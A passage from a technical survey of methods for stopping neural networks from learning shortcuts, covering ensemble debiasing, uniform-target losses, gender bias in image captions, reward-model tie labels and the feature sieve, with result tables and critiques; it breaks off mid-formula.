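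Some methods do the opposite and train the question-only model to predict the answer confidently, so that it can absorb the shortcut during training and leave the main model to learn the rest. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a bias-only model whose only input was the question type. They then trained the main model in an ensemble with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescaling the products to sum to one. At test time they used the main model alone.

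Suppose the bias-only model gives tennis a probability of 0.8 and skiing 0.2, and the main model starts at 0.5 for each. The ensemble multiplies the two predictions and normalises, which gives 0.8 for tennis and 0.2 for skiing. The gradient on the main model's tennis logit then has size 0.2 for a picture of tennis and 0.8 for a picture of skiing. Learning that tennis is common would reduce the loss only a little, since the ensemble's prediction already reflects this, but learning to recognise skis would reduce it a lot. If the bias-only model's output were uniform, the ensemble's prediction would equal the main model's, and the main model would train as it would without the bias-only model.

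Both aims can work because they use the branch differently. A uniform target or a reversed gradient changes the features that the branch receives, so it can destroy information that the main model needs. The ensemble changes how much each training example affects the main model's updates. The question encoding can therefore keep all its information, which suits a task where the question is both a shortcut and an essential input.

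The simple product raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.2% to 39.9%. A version in which the main model learns how much to rely on the bias-only model for each example reached 48.7%. Because the main model could learn to set that reliance to zero, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of the bias component. The penalty minimises entropy, the reverse of what Ramakrishnan and colleagues did to their head. It raised accuracy to 52.1%, but Clark and colleagues chose its weight on the test set. When retrained on VQA v2, the version with the penalty scored 56.4%, compared with 63.3% without it.

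These results share the faults of VQA-CP, but Clark and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which the model judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. They added a token that matched the correct label 80% of the time in training but was random in the test, so inverting the training pattern would not help. Accuracy was 69.4% with ordinary training, 76.3% with the simple product and 78.9% when the token was also random in training. The product therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. It worked less well when another feature revealed whether the token was reliable, because the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's predictions.

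*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) builds a similar effect into a branch that trains together with the main model. The branch uses the question to produce a mask, which multiplies the main model's score for each answer by a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, most bananas in the training pictures are yellow. The mask lowers the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06, so that example has little influence, and raises the loss for a green banana from 0.69 to 1.20.

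RUBi was more accurate than Ramakrishnan and colleagues' two terms on both of the models they used, with 37.6% against 33.3% for SAN and 44.2% against 41.2% for UpDn. On Cadene and colleagues' own model, it raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1% but lowered it on VQA v2 by 1.9 points. Accuracy on "other" questions stayed at 43.2%, so all of the gain on VQA-CP v2 came from yes/no and number questions. The correlation between the model's attention and the regions people found relevant also hardly changed, going from 0.431 to 0.443.

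### Language priors in current multimodal models

Today's models learn from far more text and images, but they still sometimes answer from expectation. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible scenes. They first asked each multiple-choice question without the picture to find the model's expectation, then counted how often the model kept a wrong expectation after seeing the picture. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 72% for small open models. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, although the largest model in each of the six open families had a lower rate than the smallest.

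A model could lower this rate by avoiding its first guess, much as on VQA-CP. But with four options, a model that avoids the expected answer and guesses among the other three would be right only a third of the time, so accuracy well above that requires some use of the picture.

Ma and colleagues compared eight remedies on one open model, none of them a question-only adversary. The most similar remedy subtracts the model's text-only scores from its scores with the picture, and also strengthens its attention to the image. It lowered the rate from 42.7% to 39.0%. Asking the model for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate to 47.7%. Training on sentences about rare but real situations, which softens the model's expectations without directly suppressing them, lowered it to 35.1%. Another training method lowered it to 32.1%, but also changed what the model expected, with the number of questions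 it answered correctly without the picture rising from 147 to 385.

How much a model can answer without the picture depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models answered 1 to 9% of its questions correctly without the picture. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60% without the picture and 57 to 94% with it, though guessing among the listed options may account for much of the score without the picture. A high score without the picture shows that questions can be answered from the text or by guessing, but not that a model ignores the picture when it has one.

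## Training the main model to be unsure when only the shortcut is visible

Another design has no separate branch and applies the uniform target to the model's main prediction. The model trains on ordinary inputs with their true labels, and also on inputs with the core feature removed. In the cow example, the altered inputs would be photographs with the animal covered, and their target would be equal probabilities for cow and camel.

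### The constant head and the masked-input escape

A head that gives the same output for every image no longer works, because the same head must also classify the ordinary photographs. If its weights were all zero, the uniform-target loss would be at its minimum, but the ordinary loss would stay at 0.693, the value for giving two classes equal probability.

The design also avoids the conflict that arises when the attribute is correlated with the target, because a covered photograph contains no animal for the encoder to discard. A model that uses only the animal's shape can classify every ordinary photograph correctly and still give a uniform prediction for every covered one, so both losses can reach their minimum at once.

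A model that uses the background can also be unsure about photographs in which the animal is covered, if it learns to recognise them and be unsure only on those. Let s be +1 for a cow, −1 for a camel and 0 for a covered animal, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the model's logit for "cow" is v·s + w·b, its logit for a covered photograph is w·b, and the uniform-target loss forces w to zero. But a neural network can also compute |s|·b, which equals b when an animal is visible and zero when it is covered. If the logit is v·s + w·|s|·b, it is zero for covered photographs, so the model gives "cow" and "camel" equal probability. For ordinary photographs the logit is still v·s + w·b, and the loss no longer restricts w, so the model can rely on the background as much as before.

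A model can learn to be unsure only when it detects that a photograph is masked, and still rely on the background in other photographs. Masking often leaves a visible trace, such as a grey patch, which makes detection easier. Removing the trace would not prevent this, because the missing animal is also a sign of masking. A uniform output on masked photographs is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the background. A proper test has to change the background while the animal is visible.

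### "Man" and "woman" in image captions

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) applied this design to a photo-captioning model in *Women also Snowboard*. Such models can exaggerate associations in their training data. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by people used a male word, compared with 81% of those written by an ordinary model.

The team covered each person with the picture's average colour, using outlines that came with the dataset. Wherever the reference caption had "man" or "woman", they applied the appearance confusion loss to the model's prediction for that word:

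|p(woman) − p(man)|

All other words kept the ordinary cross-entropy, so the model still learned to describe the rest of the masked picture.

This loss compares only two words, so it is also zero when both are improbable and the model gives most of its probability to "person". If the model gives "man" probability 0.9 and "woman" 0.1, the loss's gradient on each of their logits has size 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with 0.40 for the uniform target. At 0.999 and 0.001, it is 0.002. The loss therefore pushes weakly against very confident predictions, as entropy maximisation and gradient reversal do. Burns and colleagues gave it ten times the weight of the other losses.

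The accompanying confident loss applies to unmasked pictures. For a picture of a woman, the loss is p(man)/p(woman), with a tiny constant added to the denominator. For a picture of a man, the ratio is reversed. If the picture shows a woman and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the loss is 0.4. The model can therefore keep the loss low without choosing a gendered word.

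The original test set had about three pictures of men for every picture of a woman, and a balanced set had 500 of each. In the table, an error is a caption with the wrong gender; neutral words such as "person" don't count. The ratio gap is the difference between the women-to-men ratio in the model's captions and the same ratio in captions written by people.

| Training | Error, original set | Error, balanced set | Ratio gap, balanced set | Women in original set: right / wrong / neutral |
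|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 19.3% | 0.51 | 46% / 34% / 20% |
| More weight on gender words | 13.6% | 16.3% | 0.35 | 61% / 30% / 10% |
| Confusion loss only | 9.6% | 13.9% | 0.40 | 46% / 25% / 29% |
| Confident loss only | 7.6% | 10.1% | 0.26 | 56% / 16% / 28% |
| Both | 7.0% | 8.1% | 0.13 | 57% / 13% / 30% |

The confusion loss alone made the model more cautious but no better at recognising women. It replaced about nine percentage points of wrong captions with neutral ones and left the share of correct captions unchanged. The confident loss alone did more on every measure. Adding the confusion loss to it cut error on the balanced set by another two percentage points and halved the ratio gap. For pictures of men, the two losses together lowered the share of correct captions from 75% to 59%, with neutral captions accounting for almost all of the difference. METEOR, a standard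 measure of caption quality, fell from 25.2 to 24.3.

Results varied by object. With both losses, the error rate fell from 27.7% to 18.1% for pictures with kitchens but rose from 7.3% to 8.1% for snowboards. Using only the confident loss reduced the snowboard error rate to 3.1%.

The model did not fully reach the target on masked test pictures. Its captions mentioned men 2.87 times as often as women with the confusion loss alone, 3.45 times with the confident loss alone and 1.98 times with both. These ratios may overstate the imbalance in the probabilities, since a model that gives "man" a slightly higher probability every time could write it every time. The outline of the covered person may also have revealed some information about gender.

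The masked-input escape cannot explain all of these results, because the confusion loss also changed the captions of unmasked pictures. To see what the model relied on, Burns and colleagues blanked out one small region at a time and recorded which one most affected the probability of "man". That region was on the person in 40% of cases after ordinary training, 47% with the confusion loss, 48% with the confident loss and 51% with both. With the added losses, the model relied more on the person, but in about half of the pictures something else still mattered most.

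### Inputs reduced to a few words

In text, researchers can remove evidence by deleting words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a trained model's prediction, stopping before the prediction changed. Often only one or two words remained. Given a passage, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

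Feng and colleagues then trained the models further, maximising entropy on the reduced inputs and using the ordinary loss on complete ones. The table shows scores on complete inputs and the average number of words left when the team repeated the reduction on the new models.

| Task | Score before → after | Words left before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.3 → 5.0 |
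| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.5 → 2.2 |
| Visual question answering | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.3 → 2.9 |

The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". People also answered the reduced reading questions better, scoring 52 instead of 32. The reduction was rerun on the new models, so these gains were not limited to the fragments used in training. But in two of the three tasks, the models still kept their predictions when only two or three words were left, and the paper did not test them on shifted data.

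As a control, Feng and colleagues trained on inputs shortened to the same lengths by deleting random words, and neither the scores nor the reduced lengths improved. This suggests that the choice of fragments matters, and that a model can learn to be unsure about one kind of incomplete input without becoming unsure about another.

*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used the uniform target to stop text classifiers from relying on a few keywords. For example, a classifier may label any text containing "apple" as being about the company Apple. The method chose as keywords the words that received the most attention in an ordinary model, deleted a random selection of the other words, and trained the classifier to give a uniform output on what remained. A second loss trained the classifier to reconstruct missing keywords from their context.

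They argue that the uniform target does not harm accuracy because the masked sentences are unrealistic. But this also means that a model that can recognise unrealistic sentences can meet the uniform target on them without changing its predictions on real ones.

One test measured how well models distinguished Amazon reviews of familiar product categories from reviews of unfamiliar ones. The AUC was 0.806 for the ordinary model, 0.826 with the uniform target, 0.833 with reconstruction and 0.855 with both. The uniform target still reached 0.815 when the keywords were chosen at random. This test can't rule out that the model simply became unsure whenever a text looked odd, which could also raise the AUC. Better evidence comes from sentiment classifiers trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews. Using both losses reduced the drop in accuracy from 19.2 to 10.9 points, though this does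 not show how much the uniform target contributed.

### Shortcut phrases in selected rationales

Some text classifiers have a selector, which picks out a few words as the reason for a decision (the rationale), and a predictor, which classifies the text from those words alone. In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) used human-marked rationales to find shortcuts in such a system.

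The researchers first trained a selector and predictor without any marked rationales, then ran the selector on texts where people had marked the relevant words. If it picked three or more consecutive words that nobody had marked, they treated the phrase as a shortcut. One such phrase, from a film review, was "received a lukewarm response on review sites". This procedure may also mistake valid evidence for a shortcut if the annotators didn't mark it.

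The final model trains on a mixture of texts with and without marked rationales. For each shortcut phrase z, the variant called SSR-unif adds the loss

KL(u ‖ p(y | z))

with a weight of 0.1, where p(y | z) is the predictor's output when it sees only the phrase. The same predictor also classifies the texts without marked rationales, so what it learns from the phrases can carry over to them.

The other variant, SSR-virt, is meant to extend the loss to texts whose shortcut phrases are unknown. An extra encoder learns to estimate the features of a shortcut phrase from the complete text. The researchers freeze this encoder, apply it to the unmarked texts and train a linear head to give a uniform output on the estimated features. The main predictor uses the same head, so setting the head's weights to zero would make the output uniform but ruin the main predictions. Because the extra encoder is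 frozen, the uniform target can change only the head, so the method should work only if the main encoder represents shortcuts in a similar way to the extra encoder.

Yue and colleagues tested both variants on five datasets, with rationales marked in 25% of the training texts. Each cell gives the F1 score for classification, then the F1 score for the overlap between selected and human-marked words.

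| Dataset | No shortcut loss | SSR-unif | SSR-virt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (sentiment) | 89.8 / 30.4 | 94.3 / 33.2 | 90.0 / 34.6 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 63.3 / 55.4 | 62.8 / 56.2 | 64.2 / 57.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 57.3 / 43.0 | 60.8 / 47.6 | 58.2 / 43.8 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 46.1 / 25.1 | 46.8 / 26.8 | 50.4 / 31.3 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 82.6 / 40.7 | 86.8 / 46.6 | 87.1 / 47.0 |

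SSR-unif improved classification on four of the five datasets and word selection on all five. SSR-virt was better than SSR-unif at classification on three datasets and at word selection on four.

How much the uniform target itself contributed is less clear. When the selector and predictor in SSR-unif had separate encoders, classification fell below the first column on four of the five datasets, so the gains depended on sharing an encoder. Yue and colleagues use a model trained with marked rationales for all the texts as an ablation of the uniform target, and report that SSR-unif outperforms it. But SSR-unif had the higher classification score on only two datasets, and the two models received different numbers of marked rationales. A fairer comparison added the same loss to an existing method that already used every marked rationale. On Movies, that method's classification score rose from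 92.9 to 94.7 and its word-selection score from 40.2 to 43.2.

The gains were also larger on shifted data. The team trained models on the Movies dataset of reviews by ordinary viewers, and tested them on similar reviews from IMDb and on short reviews by professional critics.

| Training | IMDb | Critics' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No marked rationales | 85.3 | 45.3 |
| Marked rationales, no shortcut loss | 89.5 | 75.9 |
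| SSR-unif | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| SSR-virt | 89.9 | 79.9 |

The shortcut losses added 3.5 to 4 points on the critics' reviews, but the marked rationales had already added about 30. The critics' reviews also differ in length and style, so they test general robustness rather than reliance on the particular phrases the method found.

In this system, it should be harder than in image captioning for the predictor to satisfy the uniform-target loss just by being unsure whenever the input is masked. The predictor often has to classify a text from a few selected words, so it cannot be unsure about every short fragment.

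*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the selector can create a shortcut even when the data contain none. If it selects a full stop from positive reviews but not from negative ones, the predictor can learn to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review. In a test on beer reviews, a predictor trained on a random-looking 10% of each text reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on complete texts scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so these contained little real evidence of sentiment.

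The remedy adds an attacker, which searches each text for words that make the predictor give a chosen wrong answer. The predictor then trains to give a uniform output on those words, and the two steps alternate. The attacker can look for new words as the predictor changes, so the predictor cannot meet the uniform target just by recognising a fixed set. The method outperformed recent rationalisation methods on six text and two graph datasets.

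### Tie labels for reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer or use bold type, the reward model can learn to reward those features as a shortcut. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed the core evidence by pairing two answers written for other prompts with an unrelated prompt and labelling the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new prompt, but the two still differ in length and format.

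Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train on similar ties with the loss

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. This is the uniform-target loss for two classes, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. (The paper's printed objective has an extra minus sign before this term, which would reverse its effect.)

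A reward model can keep the shortcut here too, by giving equal scores when both answers are off-topic but still preferring the longer of two relevant ones. RRM's other added pairs may make this easier, since they label a relevant answer as better than an irrelevant one and so train the model to detect relevance. But they also weaken the shortcut directly, because the relevant answer is labeled better regardless of length.

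Together, the added pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, from 80.6% to 84.2%. To isolate the effect of the ties, the team trained language models with different reward models and compared their length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4's answers and their scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten.

| Reward model | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average answer length (characters) |
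|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |
| RRM with ties | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

The ties account for less than one point of the 19-point rise in win rate, and the MT-Bench score was higher without them. Nearly all the benefit came from comparing relevant answers with irrelevant ones, which *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found effective.

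Srivastava and colleagues report a clearer benefit from ties. They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained on these pairs with and without ties. Every version with ties outperformed the version without them on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters the wording or format of prompts and answers without changing their meaning.

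Ties under unrelated prompts gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which tests robustness, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. These ties may have done better there because both answers are relevant, so the reward model cannot meet the target just by detecting irrelevance. However, Srivastava and colleagues caution that the rewriting does not match the content perfectly.

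In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise the correlation between a reward model's scores and features such as length or tone. They use only ordinary answers, so a model cannot avoid the penalty by recognising masked inputs, but developers have to decide in advance which shortcuts to measure.

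## The feature sieve: a uniform target at an early layer

Most of the methods so far need attribute labels, or some way to show the model a shortcut without the core feature. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduces SIFER (Sieving Features for Robust learning), which relies on the network's depth instead. SIFER applies the uniform target to a head attached partway through the network. It assumes that shortcuts are simple, and that simple features become readable in earlier layers than complex ones.

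### Learning and forgetting steps

The auxiliary head predicts the task label, such as cow or camel, from the representation at an intermediate layer. In an ordinary training step, both the main network and the head learn to predict the label. The head's gradient does not pass into the main network, so the head can use only what the network has already learned and does not make the label easier to predict from that layer. Once every 10 to 90 batches, a forgetting step trains the layers below the head to make its output uniform, while the head and the layers above it stay fixed.

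The head receives the same representation as the upper layers, so making its output uniform could remove the animal's features along with the grass's. The method can work only if the representation keeps some label information that the head cannot extract.

Suppose the lower layers produce three numbers. The first is positive for grass and negative for sand. The other two have the same sign for a cow and opposite signs for a camel, and each on its own is positive equally often for both animals. A linear head can use the first number to predict the animal but not the other two, so the uniform target removes only the grass feature. The upper layers can still compare the two signs and recognise the animal. But if a single number encoded the animal's shape, or if the head were powerful enough to compare signs, the loss would push the lower layers to remove the core feature too. The lower layers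 could also hide the grass feature from a linear head by encoding it in a pair of signs.

The settings Tiwari and Shenoy chose do not fit this picture of a weak head at an early layer very well. They used ResNet-18, whose main layers form four stages of two blocks each, and could attach the head after any of the first three. Tuning placed it after the first stage for only one dataset, the second for two and the third for another. The head had a depth of two to four. If that depth counts the same kind of block, the head after the third stage had four blocks, while the main network had only two left. Core features may have survived because forgetting steps were 30 to 70 batches apart, rather than because the head could not decode them.

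### When the easier feature is the right one

Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may sometimes be the best one to use. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested how ease of learning affects shortcut use. They used two-part images like Kirichenko and colleagues', with the shortcut above the core feature. Both features were perfectly predictive in training, but the researchers varied which was easier to learn.

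They measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer, they classified an image by its nearest neighbours in that layer's features, and the prediction depth was the first layer after which the predicted class no longer changed. The table gives the average depth in brackets, then the accuracy in percent with the shortcut intact and with it blanked out.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Shortcut intact | Shortcut blanked out |
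|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 99.95 | 50.8 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97 | 50.5 |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Digits (2.2) | White patch (1.1) | 99.97 | 68.8 |

The networks relied on the shortcut only when it was easier than the core feature. When the photographs were the shortcut, ordinary training already gave the right result. A sieve would do harm here, because its head would learn the core feature first and the forgetting steps would push the network towards relying on the photographs.

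How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the model. Murali and colleagues describe digits with a white patch whose position reveals the label. The patch misleads a network that is sensitive to position, but not one that ignores where the parts of an image are.

### Coloured digits and paired pictures

Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on two artificial datasets, each with two classes and two perfectly predictive features. In the first, every 0 was red and every 1 was green. In the second, every image paired a 0 with a photograph of a car or a 1 with a photograph of a truck. The simple feature is colour in the first dataset and the digit in the second.

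After training, they randomised either the simple or the complex feature, so that accuracy measured how well the network used the other one. Chance was 50% in both tests. They chose in advance which feature the network should use, and tuned the method on validation images in which the other feature was random.

| Dataset and intended feature | Training | Simple feature randomised | Complex feature randomised |
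|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape | Ordinary | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| Coloured digits, shape | Sieve | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Coloured digits, colour | Ordinary | 49.2% | 96.3% |
| Coloured digits, colour | Sieve | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Paired pictures, photograph | Ordinary | 58.1% | 100% |
| Paired pictures, photograph | Sieve | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Paired pictures, digit | Ordinary | 49.2% | 100% |
| Paired pictures, digit | Sieve | 47.2% | 99.8% |

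On coloured digits, the sieve made the network rely on shape instead of colour, as intended, and the network classified the digits almost perfectly whatever their colour.

On paired pictures, the sieve reduced use of the digit from 100% to about chance, but accuracy from the photograph rose by only four points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. The photographs can support much higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues' greyscale network reached 93% on ten classes of pictures from the same collection, including cars and trucks. The sieve left a network that used neither feature well, so suppressing a shortcut does not ensure that a network learns the core feature.

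Layer-by-layer probes give results more favourable to the sieve. With ordinary training, a linear probe could tell cars from trucks to some extent in the earlier layers, but this information faded in the later ones, while the digit remained easy to decode. With the sieve, the digit became harder to decode in the early layers and the photograph easier to decode in the upper ones. Since accuracy from the photograph was still only 62.4%, the main head evidently made little use of the information gained in the upper layers. But this comparison is loose because the probes were applied to a larger network, ResNet-50.

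Tiwari and Shenoy found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict hair colour and gender was the shortcut. Gender was easier to read than hair colour after ordinary training. The sieve reversed this, mainly by making gender less readable in the upper layers.

### Results on photographs

The real-world tests used several kinds of shift. In BAR (Biased Activity Recognition), every training picture of an activity has a typical background, such as rock for climbing, while the test pictures have others, such as ice. NICO tests the recognition of animals in settings missing from the training data. ImageNet-9 has nine broad object classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ImageNet-trained models misclassify them. The third column below gives results for ordinary training that started from self-supervised features, which a network learns without labels.

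| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, self-supervised start | Best other method | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, shifted validation data | 51.9% | – | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| BAR, unshifted validation data | 35.3% | 60.9% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| CelebA hair colour, average over groups | 70.3% | 80.5% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| CelebA hair colour, conflicting images | 52.5% | 66.8% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| NICO | 75.9% | – | 88.7% | 86.2% |
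| ImageNet-9 | 90.8% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 34.2% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The sieve beat ordinary training on every test, by up to 35 points. But its network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the paper does not specify whether the ordinary networks in the second column did too. The starting weights matter, since self-supervised features alone raised accuracy on BAR from 35.3% to 60.9%. If the ordinary networks had no comparable start, much of the sieve's 30-point gain on BAR could come from pretraining. The problem is worse for ImageNet-9, because its classes are drawn from ImageNet and pretraining had already used labels for such objects.

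The third column is a safer comparison, although its pretraining was also different. The sieve scored higher by about five points on BAR, six on ImageNet-A and 21 on the conflicting CelebA images, in which hair colour does not go with gender in the usual way. The CelebA result is therefore the strongest evidence that the sieve can reduce the effect of a real shortcut. On BAR with unshifted validation data, the sieve's 1.4-point lead over the best rival was smaller than the standard deviation across its runs.

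### How validation data choose the feature

The sieve trains without attribute labels, but its results depend on five settings, including the position and depth of the head, the weight of the forgetting loss and the interval between forgetting steps. Tiwari and Shenoy chose these by accuracy on validation data. For CelebA, they used the average accuracy over groups defined by hair colour and gender, so gender labels for the validation images influenced how strongly the sieve acted and at which layer.

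The artificial datasets show how much influence validation data can have. The training images were the same whether the intended feature was shape or colour, yet the tuned networks relied on different features. Tiwari and Shenoy present this as evidence that the method can favour either feature. However, networks trained in the ordinary way already relied on colour, and the hyperparameter search included a setting with no forgetting. When colour was the intended feature, tuning may have turned the sieve off.

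Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, expect tuning to do at least as well as ordinary training because the search includes ordinary training as an option. This holds only for data like the validation set. In Murali and colleagues' experiment, a network scored 99.97% on validation images with the shortcut intact but 50.5% when the shortcut was blanked out. Someone tuning on validation accuracy would have had no reason to change that network.

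Results on BAR show that shifted validation data are not always essential. When a fifth of the training pictures, all with the usual backgrounds, were held out for validation, the search still found settings that gave 65.8% on the test. Forgetting may also have improved ordinary generalisation, which would have led the search to choose it. Using a fifth of the test pictures for validation instead raised the result to 72.1%, though some of that increase may come from the extra pictures left for training.

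### Where in the network shortcuts arise

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* tests the assumption about depth by combining layers trained on different data. To measure the early layers' contribution to encoding a shortcut, it trains them on clean data and the later layers on data with the shortcut. It then compares the error with that of a network trained entirely on the shortcut data. If training the early layers on clean data removes 40% of the extra error, the early layers account for 40% of the encoding.

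The table gives the results for ResNet-18, the architecture used for the sieve's benchmarks. The shortcuts are a small digit watermarked on each image, the background behind a bird, and gender in a hair-colour task.

| Shortcut | Up to end of second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Bird background | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
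| Gender | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |

No single part of the network produced any of the shortcuts on its own. The watermark arose earliest, as the sieve assumes for a simple visual cue, but gender arose mostly in the fourth stage. Tiwari and Shenoy's tuned CelebA model had its head after the second stage, so its forgetting steps changed only layers that accounted for about 7% of the encoding in this study.

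This is consistent with the sieve's good result on CelebA. The percentages measure how training on the shortcut data changes each part's effect on error, not where a probe could detect gender. Early layers may carry visual cues to gender even when trained on clean data, and removing those cues would leave later layers unable to detect gender.

The study also measures forgetting of the core feature, by training the early layers on shortcut data and the rest on clean data. In ResNet-18, the final linear layer accounted for 67 to 80% of the forgetting, so training only that layer on clean data removed most of the extra error. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results from refitting the last layer. The sieve's forgetting steps leave the final layer unchanged, so that layer can improve only through the ordinary steps in between.

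Across four architectures, data type and architecture explained more than four-fifths of the variation in where encoding took place. The study concludes that remedies aimed at particular layers should be designed for each dataset and architecture. It tested changes to learning rates, weight decay and frozen layers, but did not test a uniform-target loss.

*DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath et al., 2024) gives another reason to doubt that early layers mainly contain shortcuts. It probed networks of three to five layers on coloured digits. Even before training, both colour and shape were harder to decode in deeper networks, but the decline was steeper for shape. After some training, the gap between the two was also wider in the five-layer network than in the three-layer one. The core feature, here shape, may therefore be easiest to decode at an early layer, where the head is attached.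 *Complexity Matters* finds that networks do not always learn spurious and core features in separate phases, so both may be present at the head at the same time.

### A separate test on medical images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, 2025) compared their own method with one closely related to the sieve. They attached linear heads to the intermediate layers of a ResNet-18 and, after each pass through the data, retrained the heads to predict the diagnosis. They trained the network to diagnose disease while keeping the heads' outputs close to uniform. Based on their formula for the divergence from uniform, this appears to be equivalent to maximising the entropy of those outputs.

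The training images were chest X-rays or photographs of skin lesions, with an artificial shortcut that matched the diagnosis perfectly. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position. In the test images, it was equally common in both classes. Boland and colleagues' own method replaces the uniform target with the predictions of a teacher, a network trained on a fifth of the data without the shortcut. The table gives AUCs.

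| Images and shortcut | Ordinary | Uniform output | Teacher | Trained without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, noise | 0.489 | 0.635 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| Chest, fixed square | 0.533 | 0.677 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Chest, random square | 0.554 | 0.673 | 0.763 | 0.752 |
| Skin, noise | 0.521 | 0.753 | 0.775 | 0.749 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.777 | 0.809 |
| Skin, random square | 0.612 | 0.696 | 0.807 | 0.808 |

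Pushing the heads towards uniform outputs improved the AUC in all six cases, by 0.08 to 0.23. It also reduced reliance on the shortcut. Boland and colleagues compared the share of diseased cases that the network detected when the shortcut pointed to the right answer with the share it detected when the shortcut pointed to the wrong one. The difference was 0.78 to 1.00 after ordinary training and 0.04 to 0.35 with the uniform target. All the methods used validation images in which the shortcut was balanced, so better validation data cannot explain the improvement.

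The teacher did better still in every case, probably because it also showed the network what to learn. A uniform target can only discourage features, which for the squares left a clear gap between the uniform-target networks and those trained without a shortcut. This was a milder form of what happened with the paired pictures.

Boland and colleagues measured how confident an ordinary network's heads were at each depth. The heads became overconfident in the earliest layers when the shortcut was noise, but mostly in later layers when it was the squares. A head at one early layer would probably detect the noise more easily than the squares, though they did not test the uniform target at early and late layers separately.

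Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested a modified version of the sieve on their own dataset, alongside two other remedies. Their experiments do not check the original benchmark results.

### Early readouts as a warning

An early head can also identify examples that need attention, without erasing any features. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) used one in distillation, where a small student network learns to match a larger teacher's predictions.

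They trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one pass through the data and attached a linear head at each layer. The early heads misclassified nearly all the birds on unusual backgrounds, and did so with more confidence than in their other errors. They also misclassified many ordinary examples, so only about 10 to 20% of all the misclassified images came from the worst group. This is why the method, DeDiER, takes confidence into account. If the early head is right about an example, the distillation loss for that example has a weight of one. If the head is wrong, the weight is

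exp(β · mᵅ)

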